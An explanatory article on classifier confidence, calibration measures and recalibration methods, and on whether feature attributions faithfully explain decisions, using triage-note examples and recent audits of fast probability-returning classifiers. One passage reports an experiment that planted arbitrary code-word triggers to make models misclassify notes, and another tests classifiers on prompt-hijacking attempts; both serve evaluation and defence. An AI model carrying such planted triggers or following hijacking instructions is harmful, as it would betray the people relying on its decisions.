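# Calibrated confidence and sparse feature attributions as reasons for a classifier's decision

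## A decision, a confidence and a list of reasons

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might sort loan applications into "will repay" or "will default". A hospital's might sort emergency room patients into "urgent" or "not urgent", based on the note a nurse types when each patient arrives. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the decision. People usually call that probability the model's confidence.

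Software often presents a classifier's decision with a confidence and a short list of the parts of the input that drove the result, both meant to justify the decision. A nurse might read "urgent, 99%, because of low blood pressure" on a screen and act on it. How well the number and the reason justify the decision depends on how the software produced them and whether anyone has checked them.

Some fast text classifiers return a probability for each option the caller supplies, but no explanatory text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits a family of these classifiers, the first of which was released in September 2026. In one example, the input is a note about a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pressure spreading to his left arm, a blood pressure of 68/40 and cold, clammy skin. The model assigned 0.896 to "immediate", 0.061 to "urgent" and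 0.043 to "non-urgent". Delaunay warns that users can easily over-trust bare numbers like these. Getting reasons as well requires running a separate explanation method.

### Features, log-odds and attributions

A feature is one piece of the input, such as the income field on a loan form or a single word in a nurse's note.

Near 0 and 1, even a large change in evidence barely changes a probability, so people who work with classifiers often use log-odds instead. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, and 0.99 has about 4.6. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 is therefore the same increase in log-odds as going from 0.5 to roughly 0.92. Delaunay shows why this matters for explanations with the example of a note that contains two redundant warning signs. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8,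 a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so someone looking only at the probability would conclude that the sign hardly mattered.

An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one output. Another of Delaunay's notes describes a 23-year-old woman who has been seizing for over five minutes, again with a blood pressure of 68/40. The model gave a probability of 0.968 that she needed immediate care. Deleting the word "seizing" lowered that probability by 0.20, and deleting the "40" from the blood pressure reading lowered it by 0.05. These two drops, the largest in the note, are attributions of the simplest kind.

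Every attribution depends on a comparison with another input, and changing that input can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. A standard method gives each feature half of the credit when both are 0 in the comparison input, but gives the second feature all of it when only the second is 0. Both results are correct for their respective comparisons. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect in the world. A large attribution for "high card balance" doesn't predict how an applicant's score would change if she paid off the card, since doing so would probably change other fields on her form too.

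A rationale is a subset of the features, offered as the reason without any weights. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the usual way to get one from an attribution is to keep the few features with the highest numbers. An attribution or rationale is sparse when it gives all but a few features zero weight or leaves them out. For the seizing patient, a two-word rationale would be "seizing" and "40". Software can then insert these into a stock sentence, called a template reason, such as "immediate because of seizure and low blood pressure". The attribution does not include the step from "40" to low blood pressure, which somebody had to decide on separately.

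People want such reasons for practical purposes, and they want them short. A nurse with a full waiting room will not read forty weights. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer trying to find which irrelevant feature caused a model's error. A refused loan applicant who learns that her card balance counted against her can check whether the balance on file is correct. United States law also requires a creditor who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons.

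### Three questions in one line

"Urgent, 99%, because of low blood pressure" combines a decision, a confidence and a reason. Each raises a separate question, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

A decision made with 99% confidence can still be wrong. Whether it is right depends on the patient's condition, which the doctors will find out.

The model is calibrated at 99% confidence if about 99 in 100 of the decisions it makes at that confidence are right. Checking this takes many past decisions made at about 99%, with known outcomes, so one patient is not enough. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) makes the point with a classifier that routes a customer's message and returns "billing, 0.97". The number supports a claim about groups of decisions, but not about this message in particular.

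Whether low blood pressure drove this output is a question about the model. One can test this by running the model again on the note with the blood pressure removed or changed, without knowing whether the patient really was urgent. The test also applies to wrong decisions, and a developer looking for a fault most wants to find the features that drove those.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated even if the reason displayed for its decision is wrong. Suppose a model has learned that notes mentioning a certain treatment bay nearly always concern urgent patients. It could be right about this patient, and about 99 in 100 of the patients it scores at 99%, even though the displayed reason, low blood pressure, did not affect the output. Or a model might use blood pressure exactly as the screen indicates and still be badly overconfident, getting only 80 of every 100 patients it scores at 99%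 right.

Brom tested whether explanations are more reliable when confidence is high, in an audit of two classifiers of the same kind as Delaunay's, one of them in several versions. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. When a right answer and a wrong answer were drawn at random, the right one had the higher confidence in 80% to 96% of pairs, counting ties as half. To test the explanations, Brom deleted words in order of their supposed importance and recorded how quickly the probability collapsed, since a good ranking should make it collapse early. The rank correlation between confidence and this measure never exceeded 0.38 in absolute value. The two are weakly related, but far too weakly for a confidence of 99% to guarantee that the listed words are good reasons.

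### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

When a nurse sees "low blood pressure" next to "urgent", she will probably agree, because low blood pressure is a good medical reason to hurry. Her agreement rests on her knowledge of medicine, so it isn't evidence about what the model computed.

The standard terms for this distinction are faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations that then writes one for each of the model's decisions. It will learn to write plausible explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model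 did.

Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An absurd reason would at least have put her on guard. A faithful but implausible explanation can still be useful. "Treatment bay 1" is a terrible medical reason, but if the model did rely on it, the developer needs to know.

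Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human-provided correct answers, because these reflect what a model ought to do, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well.

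Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the punctuation, so their decisions improve. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example seems decisive to me on this narrow point, though the system is still useful, as Jacovi and Goldberg grant.

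A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), took a harder line on plausibility. It treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because an explanation can be convincing even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Human explanations serve several purposes, including learning, checking somebody else's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. A reader of "because of low blood pressure" can't tell from the words alone which purpose shaped them.

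We should not expect a short list of reasons to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose instead to assess how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### Two models that agree on the same note

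An invented example illustrates these distinctions. An emergency-room note can contain two warning signs, low blood pressure (A) and a seizure (B). Two models read the note and return a probability of "urgent". The "either" model returns a high probability if at least one sign is present, while the "both" model does so only if both are. The log-odds are in brackets.

| Signs in the note | "Either" model | "Both" model |
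|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 (−3.9) | 0.02 (−3.9) |
| A only | 0.97 (3.5) | 0.02 (−3.9) |
| B only | 0.97 (3.5) | 0.02 (−3.9) |
| A and B | 0.99 (4.6) | 0.99 (4.6) |

On the full note, the two models each return "urgent" at 0.99, and "because of A and B" looks like a fair reason in each case. Deleting A lowers the "either" model's confidence in "urgent" to 0.97 and the "both" model's to 0.02.

The difference matters if A was a mistake, for instance because the blood pressure cuff had slipped. When a nurse corrects the reading, the "either" model keeps the patient in the urgent group because of the seizure alone, but the "both" model reverses its decision. She can't tell from the list "A, B" which model she is using, because the list doesn't show whether one reason is enough or both are needed.

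Cutting the list down to A alone makes things worse. Shanklin and colleagues point out that people can take a rationale to mean either that the output depends on the named features or that those features are enough to support it. For the "either" model, A is enough to support the output, but the output barely depends on it. For the "both" model, the output depends entirely on A, but A is far from enough to support it.

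Hospital records of patients who had only one of the signs would show which model describes patients more accurately, but not which of the two the hospital's computer is running. We can find that out by deleting one sign from one note and running the computer's model on the edited note.

In real models, a penalty can require two factors to occur together, or it can apply when either one occurs. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. They also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so a method that changes one factor at a time attributes the penalty to neither.

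Delaunay instructed models to classify a routine, non-urgent note as "immediate" if it contained arbitrary code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt". In 16 cases either of two words was enough, and in another 16 both had to appear. Because the experimenter wrote the rule, an explanation method's output can be compared with the known correct reason, provided that the model follows the rule. Across all 86 planted cases, the smallest of the five models did so only 33.7% of the time.

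## What calibrated confidence means and how it is produced

A model can be calibrated at 99% confidence and badly off at 80%. Calibration without qualification requires confidence to match the share of right decisions at every level the model outputs. For two classes, "urgent" and "not urgent", the formal condition is

P(urgent | the model outputs p) = p, for every p that occurs.

The left side is the share of patients who are urgent among those for whom the model outputs p. This share describes a group of patients, not a single patient, which is why Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) call calibration a group-level property in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*.

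With three or more classes, calibration can be a weaker or a stronger condition. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes top-class calibration, which requires only that the highest probability match the accuracy, from full calibration, which requires all the probabilities to match the class frequencies. Suppose a triage model outputs 0.7 for "immediate", 0.2 for "urgent" and 0.1 for "non-urgent" on each of 100 notes. If 70 patients need immediate care and the other 30 are non-urgent, the model is top-class calibrated on these notes. It is not fully calibrated, because its probabilities imply 20 urgent patients and there are none. A hospital that used them to set aside 20 urgent beds would leave those beds empty.

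Full calibration is also harder to check, because a direct check compares patients whose notes received the same three probabilities, and few notes share all three. The usual measures therefore use one number per prediction, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) points out that the most common of them estimates only the top-class calibration error.

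### Expected calibration error

Suppose a model has labelled 100 patients' notes "urgent", 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. Doctors later find that 48 of the 60 and 26 of the 40 were urgent. The model was right 80% of the time at 0.9, so it was overconfident there by 0.10. At 0.6 it was right 65% of the time, so it was underconfident by 0.05.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils such gaps down to one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

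ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. With one bin for each group of notes, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

If all 100 notes go into a single bin running from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74, and the ECE is 0.04. The model and patients are the same, but the ECE has halved because the overconfidence in one group has partly cancelled the underconfidence in the other. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can conceal opposite errors in this way. According to a short proof in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), if the true frequencies were known, binning could lower the apparent error but never raise it.

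In a limited sample, chance pushes the figure up instead. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten notes a confidence of 0.9, nine right answers would produce a gap of zero, but eight or ten would produce a gap of 0.1. These gaps never cancel because the formula uses absolute values. The average gap for ten such notes is about 0.07, even though the true gap is zero. With 1,000 notes, the average falls below 0.01. Splitting the same data into more bins increases this false error because each bin holds fewer notes. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) studies a version of the measure with squared gaps and finds that the bias never quite disappears, though it becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

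According to *Why Constants Matter*, the power of a binned test to detect small calibration errors depends on nε²/√(2N), where n is the number of cases, ε is the size of the error visible in the bins and N is the number of bins. Keeping the same power therefore takes twice as many cases if the number of bins quadruples, and four times as many if the error is half as large.

The placement of the bin edges also matters. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same size, such as ten intervals of 0.1. Most of a confident model's predictions fall in the top bin, and the few in each of the other bins give noisy estimates. Equal-mass bins each hold roughly the same number of predictions, which makes the estimates steadier, but a single bin can then span a wide range of confidence, and opposite errors within it can again cancel out.

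Researchers have tried to remove the analyst's choice of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a rule that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted function that predicts how far off each probability is. For the ordinary ECE with absolute gaps, the estimate is unbiased as long as that function correctly predicts whether each probability is too high or too low. An ECE reported without its binning rule and sample size is hard to interpret, and comparing two such figures from different papers is even harder.

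### Calibrated and useless

In the example, 74 of the 100 patients were urgent. A classifier that gave every note a 74% probability of being urgent would have an ECE of zero on these notes, but it would not help a nurse decide whom to see first.

In real comparisons, a predictor that ignores its input can score well on calibration. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on binary classification tasks with tabular data. One of them always outputs the frequency of the class in the training data, whatever the input. It came first on a calibration index closely related to the ECE, with an average rank of 3.16.

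The sign lacks discrimination, the ability to give urgent patients higher scores than others. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent, so lower is better. In the example, the first 60 notes contribute 48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² = 10.2 and the other 40 contribute 26 × 0.4² + 14 × 0.6² = 9.2, so the score is 19.4/100 = 0.194.

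The score splits exactly into three parts when all the predictions in a group have the same probability:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, here 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0070. Despite the name, a higher value is worse. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall 74%, here 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. Uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. It depends only on the mix of patients and equals the sign's Brier score.

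The model does slightly worse than the sign. It sorts patients a little, which lowers its score by 0.0054, but its miscalibration raises it by 0.0070. Correcting the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.65 without changing the sorting would reduce the score to 0.187, which is better than the sign's.

The Brier score is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the true probability. If 80% of the cases in a group are urgent, stating 0.8 for each gives an expected score of 0.160, and stating 0.9 gives 0.170. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, is also proper. It penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does, and it is infinite when something happens that was assigned a probability of exactly 0.

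Neither score measures calibration alone. A model's Brier score can improve because it separates patients better, even as its calibration gets worse. To avoid this problem, Berta and colleagues rank recalibration methods by how much they lower the Brier score. A function applied to a model's outputs cannot add information about the patients, so it cannot improve discrimination in the sense the Brier score measures. Any fall in the score after recalibration must therefore come from better calibration. The paper reports ECE only as a diagnostic because it favours methods that use binning.

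### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Recalibration learns a function that converts a trained model's outputs into better probabilities, without changing the model. Fitting this function requires cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the model, because a model's outputs tend to be more accurate on its training data than on new data. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, tried reusing the training data to fit the function. This often worked well on larger data sets, but it gave very poor results for a method that averages many decision trees, which was otherwise the best classifier in the experiment.

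John Platt devised Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers that output a score rather than a probability. When the model already outputs probabilities, Platt scaling converts each one to log-odds, multiplies by a slope a, adds a shift b, and converts the result back to a probability. The values used for a and b are those that minimise log loss on the held-out cases. In the example, a = 0.43 and b = 0.45 give the correct probabilities, changing 0.9 to 0.80 and 0.6 to 0.65.

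Platt added a safeguard against extreme values. If the held-out data contain 98 urgent patients, the fit uses 99/100 as their target instead of 1. A positive slope keeps the patients in the same order, but the fit can still move a patient's probability across 0.5 and so reverse a decision.

Some software applies Platt's curve directly to the probabilities instead of to their log-odds. Berta and colleagues tested the version in scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, and found that it made classical models worse on tabular data. The log-odds version was among the three best methods for two classes on average across all their benchmarks.

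Platt's method assumes a particular S-shaped curve, but the true relation may have another shape. In an extreme case given by Vovk and colleagues, a support vector machine's scores can bunch up around −1 and +1 when there is enough data, so any S-shaped curve yields only two probabilities. If patients' true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the method could at best output about 0.25 for half the patients and 0.75 for the rest.

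Temperature scaling is a simpler method that divides all the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature, again chosen to minimise log loss on held-out cases. A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. At T = 2 this becomes 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.81. Probabilities move towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1.

With several classes, temperature scaling divides the logarithm of each probability by T, exponentiates the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 2, the probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 for the patient with chest pressure in Delaunay's audit would become 0.676, 0.176 and 0.148. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted class stays the same. This makes the method attractive to anyone who wants better probabilities without revalidating the decisions.

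In the example of the 100 notes, the model is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6. A single temperature cannot correct both errors, because it would have to lower one confidence and raise the other. The best fit, T = 1.5, turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.57, so calibration gets much better for the larger group, at 0.9, and worse for the smaller group, at 0.6.

| Probabilities used | 60 notes (80% urgent) | 40 notes (65% urgent) | ECE | Brier score |
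|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.194 |
| The sign | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.192 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.190 |
| Platt scaling | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 |

These figures overstate how well the methods work, because the example fits and scores them on the same 100 notes. On new patients, Platt scaling would not reach an ECE of zero.

### Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

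Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, not that it follows a particular curve. It sorts the held-out cases by score and starts with each case's outcome as its probability. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, it pools the two and gives both their average. It repeats this until the probabilities never fall as the score rises.

For example, five patients might have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second patient has a lower score than the third but a higher outcome, so the method pools the two at 0.5. The calibrated scores are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method keeps the patients in order but creates ties, and like Platt scaling, it can reverse a decision.

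Isotonic regression also assigns certainty on little evidence. Because one patient with a score of 0.2 was not urgent, every later patient with a score that low gets a probability of 0. If any of them is urgent, the log loss is infinite. Vovk and colleagues found that isotonic regression had infinite log loss for all six classifiers they tried on a standard data set of census records, with 4,000 cases for training and 1,000 for recalibration.

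Venn-Abers prediction uses isotonic regression to give a range of probabilities, which is wide when there is little evidence. When a new patient arrives, one adds her to the held-out cases with the label 0 and fits isotonic regression to get her probability, p0. Then one changes her label to 1 and fits again to get p1. Suppose her score is 0.6. With label 0, the outcomes in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and pooling gives her p0 = 1/3. With label 1, they are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and she gets p1 = 1. The interval from 0.33 to 1 is very wide, as it should be with only five held-out patients. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the interval shrinks to a single value as the data grow because one extra case hardly changes the fit.

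Vovk and Petej (2012) prove in *Venn-Abers Predictors* that at least one of the method's two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, provided that the old and new cases are independent draws from the same population. In the proof, the calibrated one is p1 if the patient turns out to be urgent and p0 if she doesn't, so nobody can tell in advance which it is, but this hardly matters if p0 and p1 are close together.

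The guarantee alone doesn't make a predictor useful, because a predictor that doesn't use the patient's data can have it too. If 30 of 99 past patients were urgent, always outputting the pair 30/100 and 31/100 satisfies the same theorem, a case Vovk and Petej discuss. Venn-Abers prediction is useful because its scores come from a model that does use the patient's data.

A screen usually has room for one number, and the standard way to merge the pair is

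p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1).

For p0 = 0.80 and p1 = 0.88, the formula gives 0.88/1.08, or about 0.81. At this value, the extra log loss from using p instead of the correct member of the pair is the same whether or not the patient turns out to be urgent. It is below the midpoint of 0.84 because an overconfident error would add more log loss. For the patient with the interval from 0.33 to 1, the merged probability is 0.6. The merged probability is never exactly 0 or 1, and if the held-out data contain 98 patients who were not urgent, it cannot fall below 1/100.

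Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that merging the pair into one probability gives up the guarantee, but in their census experiment the merged probabilities still had lower log loss than Platt scaling for all six classifiers. Vovk and Petej advise against discarding the pair, because the gap between the two values shows how uncertain the probability is. I think they are right, at least where somebody will look at the pair, since a nurse should treat "somewhere between 0.33 and 1" very differently from "0.6".

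### New populations and subgroups

All of these methods assume that the held-out cases resemble the ones the model will be used on. A function fitted in a hospital where 74% of patients are urgent will probably overestimate the probability of urgency in a clinic where 20% are. The same problem arises with altered inputs, which is why Decker and colleagues recalibrate separately on inputs with some features removed. The Venn-Abers guarantee also depends on this assumption, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states as exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely.

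Even when the assumption holds, none of the methods guarantees calibration within subgroups. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.9 probability of being urgent, and 90 of them are. The model is perfectly calibrated at 0.9 for the group as a whole. But if 76 of the 80 adults and 14 of the 20 children are urgent, the probability should have been 0.95 for the adults and 0.70 for the children.

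Recalibration cannot correct miscalibration within subgroups, because the recalibration function uses only the model's output. If an adult and a child both score 0.9, they get the same recalibrated score. The Venn-Abers guarantee also holds only on average over the population. A hospital can fit a separate function for children if the held-out cases include enough of them. But if it divides patients by age, sex, language, illness and hour of arrival, many subgroups will have too few cases to fit a function for each.

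### How well current models are calibrated

Much of the modern interest in calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues. It reported that large image classifiers of the time were accurate but overconfident, and it popularised both the ECE and temperature scaling. Calibration now varies a good deal between kinds of model.

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of recalibration methods and included the original model, without recalibration, in the comparison. On image tasks with two classes, the original model beat fewer than 20% of the methods, so recalibration nearly always helped, although these were only 13 experiments on three data sets. There was little to correct in the 832 experiments with classical models and tabular data, where the original model beat about half of the methods and even the best method beat only about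 60% of the others.

Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that strong models for tabular data seldom benefit from recalibration. Three of the best models in their study had higher log loss with recalibration than without it. Part of the difference may be due to having fewer training cases, since they had to hold some back to fit the recalibration function.

The two studies seem to disagree about Venn-Abers prediction. Manokhin and Grønhaug recommend it because it lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, more than any other method they tried. In *CalArena*, it barely improved on the uncalibrated model for tabular data. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different measures used. A few models with extreme errors can account for much of an average change in log loss, and Manokhin and Grønhaug included weak classifiers that make such errors. By Brier score, which limits the penalty for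 any one error, they found an average improvement of only 4.1%. *CalArena* uses the Brier score and counts how often a method wins, not by how much. Venn-Abers prediction may well be better at correcting very bad probabilities than at improving good ones.

Calibration methods that produce step functions generally did poorly in *CalArena*. They scored well on ECE but often worsened the predictions' Brier scores. A variant of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines did better than the standard version. More flexible curves need more data. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that, on 104 two-class data sets, a three-parameter curve outperformed simpler ones only when the held-out set was large.

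A common shortcut for models with many classes is to recalibrate each class against all the others, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This worked reasonably well when there were only a few classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Berta and colleagues found that all but one of the shortcut methods they could run made the original model worse, and the exception still performed worse than plain temperature scaling.

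Large language models can be asked to write down their confidence, which differs from a probability computed for each class. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All were overconfident, with an ECE between 0.12 and 0.40, and only one had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always states the base rate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It describes these as the best and worst calibrated models, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy, which accounts for part of the difference.

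The two benchmarks gave opposite results for longer reasoning, which made calibration worse on the market questions but generally improved it on the multiple-choice ones. Perhaps longer reasoning helps when the answer can be worked out and only raises confidence when the answer depends on future events, but neither result establishes this. *ConfidenceBench* also found that newer models are not always better calibrated, so the latest release may still be poorly calibrated.

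Delaunay measured the ECE of the fast classifiers on 300 sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues such as shared words. The four larger classifiers had an ECE between 0.030 and 0.087. A general-purpose language model had an ECE of 0.144 when Delaunay used the probability of its first word and 0.378 when it wrote out a structured answer. With only 300 cases, chance has a noticeable effect: even a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about 0.04 in a bin of 30 predictions at 0.9. The lowest ECE is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but chance variation of that size cannot explain 0.378.

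## When a reported confidence is not the chance of being right

For the man with sudden chest pressure, the model in Delaunay's audit assigned a probability of 0.896 to "immediate". Its reply also had a "confidence" field with the value 0.632, which measures how unevenly the model spread its probability over the three options. A nurse who saw only that field would probably misread it as a 63% chance that "immediate" was right.

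### One output, several confidences

Delaunay found the formula by comparing the field with the probabilities. For four of the five models in the audit, it is

confidence = 1 − H / ln K, where H = −Σ p ln p.

K is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and ln K when all the options are equally likely, so the score runs from 1 down to 0. In the example, H is 0.098 + 0.171 + 0.135 = 0.404 and ln 3 is 1.099, which gives a score of 0.632. The formula matched the field across 600 predictions, to within floating-point rounding error.

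The fifth model uses a normalised margin, (top probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K). This is 0 when the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. For the man with chest pressure it would be 0.844.

| Probabilities | Top probability | Normalised margin | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.896, 0.061, 0.043 | 0.896 | 0.844 | 0.632 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.531 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.704 |
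| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.387 |
| 0.65, 0.175, 0.175 | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.190 |

The margin and the entropy score both depend on how many options the caller lists. Adding an option that the model rules out completely raises the entropy score from 0.531 to 0.704, though the model is no surer of its answer. The entropy score can also rank the output with a top probability of 0.6 above the one with 0.65, because the second has its remaining probability spread over two options.

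These differences matter when software acts on the number. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* (Tom's Hardware) gives the example of a program that proceeds with a customer's refund if the confidence is above "say 85%". At that threshold, the chest-pressure decision passes on its top probability, narrowly fails on its margin and clearly fails on its entropy score. With three options, the entropy score reaches 0.85 only when the top probability is about 0.97, if the other two are equally likely.

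One could turn an entropy score such as 0.632 into a probability by measuring how often decisions with scores near 0.63 are right. Until someone does, the score can't be read as a 63.2% chance of being right.

Other software uses "confidence" in different ways. Box's *Metadata confidence level*, which documents a service for extracting data from files, defines the score as an estimate of how likely the extracted value is to be correct, a claim that customers can check. Extend's *Confidence Scores* describes two scores for similar work. One comes from a language model's token probabilities, and Extend is phasing it out. The other measures how reliably the software recognised the characters on the page, so it could be high for a legible date that the software has put in the wrong field. In the software library documented in scio's *Confidence Scores*, only the order of the scores matters, and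 their scale has no interpretation.

### Higher confidence and higher accuracy

The first of the fast classifiers was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), promises calibrated probabilities and confidence scores with every answer, but explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". This describes discrimination rather than calibration, because a model that is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 and 50% of the time at 0.90 would fit the description and still be badly overconfident. @IT's *「判断に文章は不要」 Jevという確率を返すモデルへの回帰*, a Japanese trade article, describes Jev's confidence score as a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

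Delaunay's audit, a single-author preprint, tested five downloadable models similar to Jev, but not Jev itself: Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B from Together AI, Nimble-9B from Bespoke Labs, and Clef-Flash-9B and Clef-27B from Cloudflare. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The developers built all five from the same family of language models, then trained them to compute all the probabilities in a single pass.

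Each model answered questions about 300 items from each of three data sets, except the largest model, which had 150 from each. One set, e-SNLI, contains ordinary pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. HANS contains pairs that mislead models relying on shared words. For example, "The nurse beside the patient slept" contains the phrase "the patient slept" but does not imply that the patient slept. The last set consists of artificial triage notes that Delaunay assembled from templates, so results on it may not carry over to real hospital notes.

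On ordinary sentence pairs, the entropy score ranked the smallest model's answers about as well as the top probability did. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher top probability 84.3% of the time and the higher entropy score 83.9% of the time. On HANS, these figures fell to 67.7% and 58.9%, so the entropy score was not much better than chance at warning of errors there.

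Part of the gap on HANS may come from how Delaunay scored the test. HANS has only two right answers, "follows" and "does not follow", so Delaunay added together the probabilities for "contradicts" and "neither". The confidence field was still based on the original three options. If a model gives 0.10 to "follows" and 0.45 to each of the others, its top probability after merging is 0.90, but its entropy score is only 0.14. Clef-27B's normalised margin rises with the top probability, so the two must rank answers identically when they use the same options. They did equally well on ordinary pairs, but the margin did slightly worse on HANS, which supports this explanation. The evidence against the entropy score is therefore weaker than it appears from the HANS figures, though the entropy score never beat the top probability there.

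A model can also rank inputs well but give them poor probabilities. Delaunay gave the models 125 attempts to hijack an AI system's instructions and 125 harmless queries. When an attack was paired with a harmless query, the smallest model gave the attack the higher probability of being an attack 93.3% of the time. But it gave most attacks a probability below 0.5, the usual cutoff, so it caught only 12 of the 125. A lower cutoff would have caught many more, but finding it takes labelled examples.

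Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* recommends choosing the cutoff from labelled cases of the kind the model will handle. The paper does this for a model that routes financial complaints, examining the scores on one batch of 300, setting the cutoff on another 300 and testing it on 3,000 more. The method works with any score that ranks answers well, even if the score is not a probability.

Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports an unofficial test in which an engineer ran Jev on 1,105 cases from a security benchmark and kept only the yes/no answers with a probability of at least 0.90. All of these answers, about 454 (41.1% of the cases), were right. A calibrated model would have got about 45 of them wrong if every probability were 0.90, or about 5 if every probability were 0.99. The perfect record is encouraging for anyone using that cutoff, but without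 the individual probabilities we can't tell whether they were calibrated.

### When the cases change

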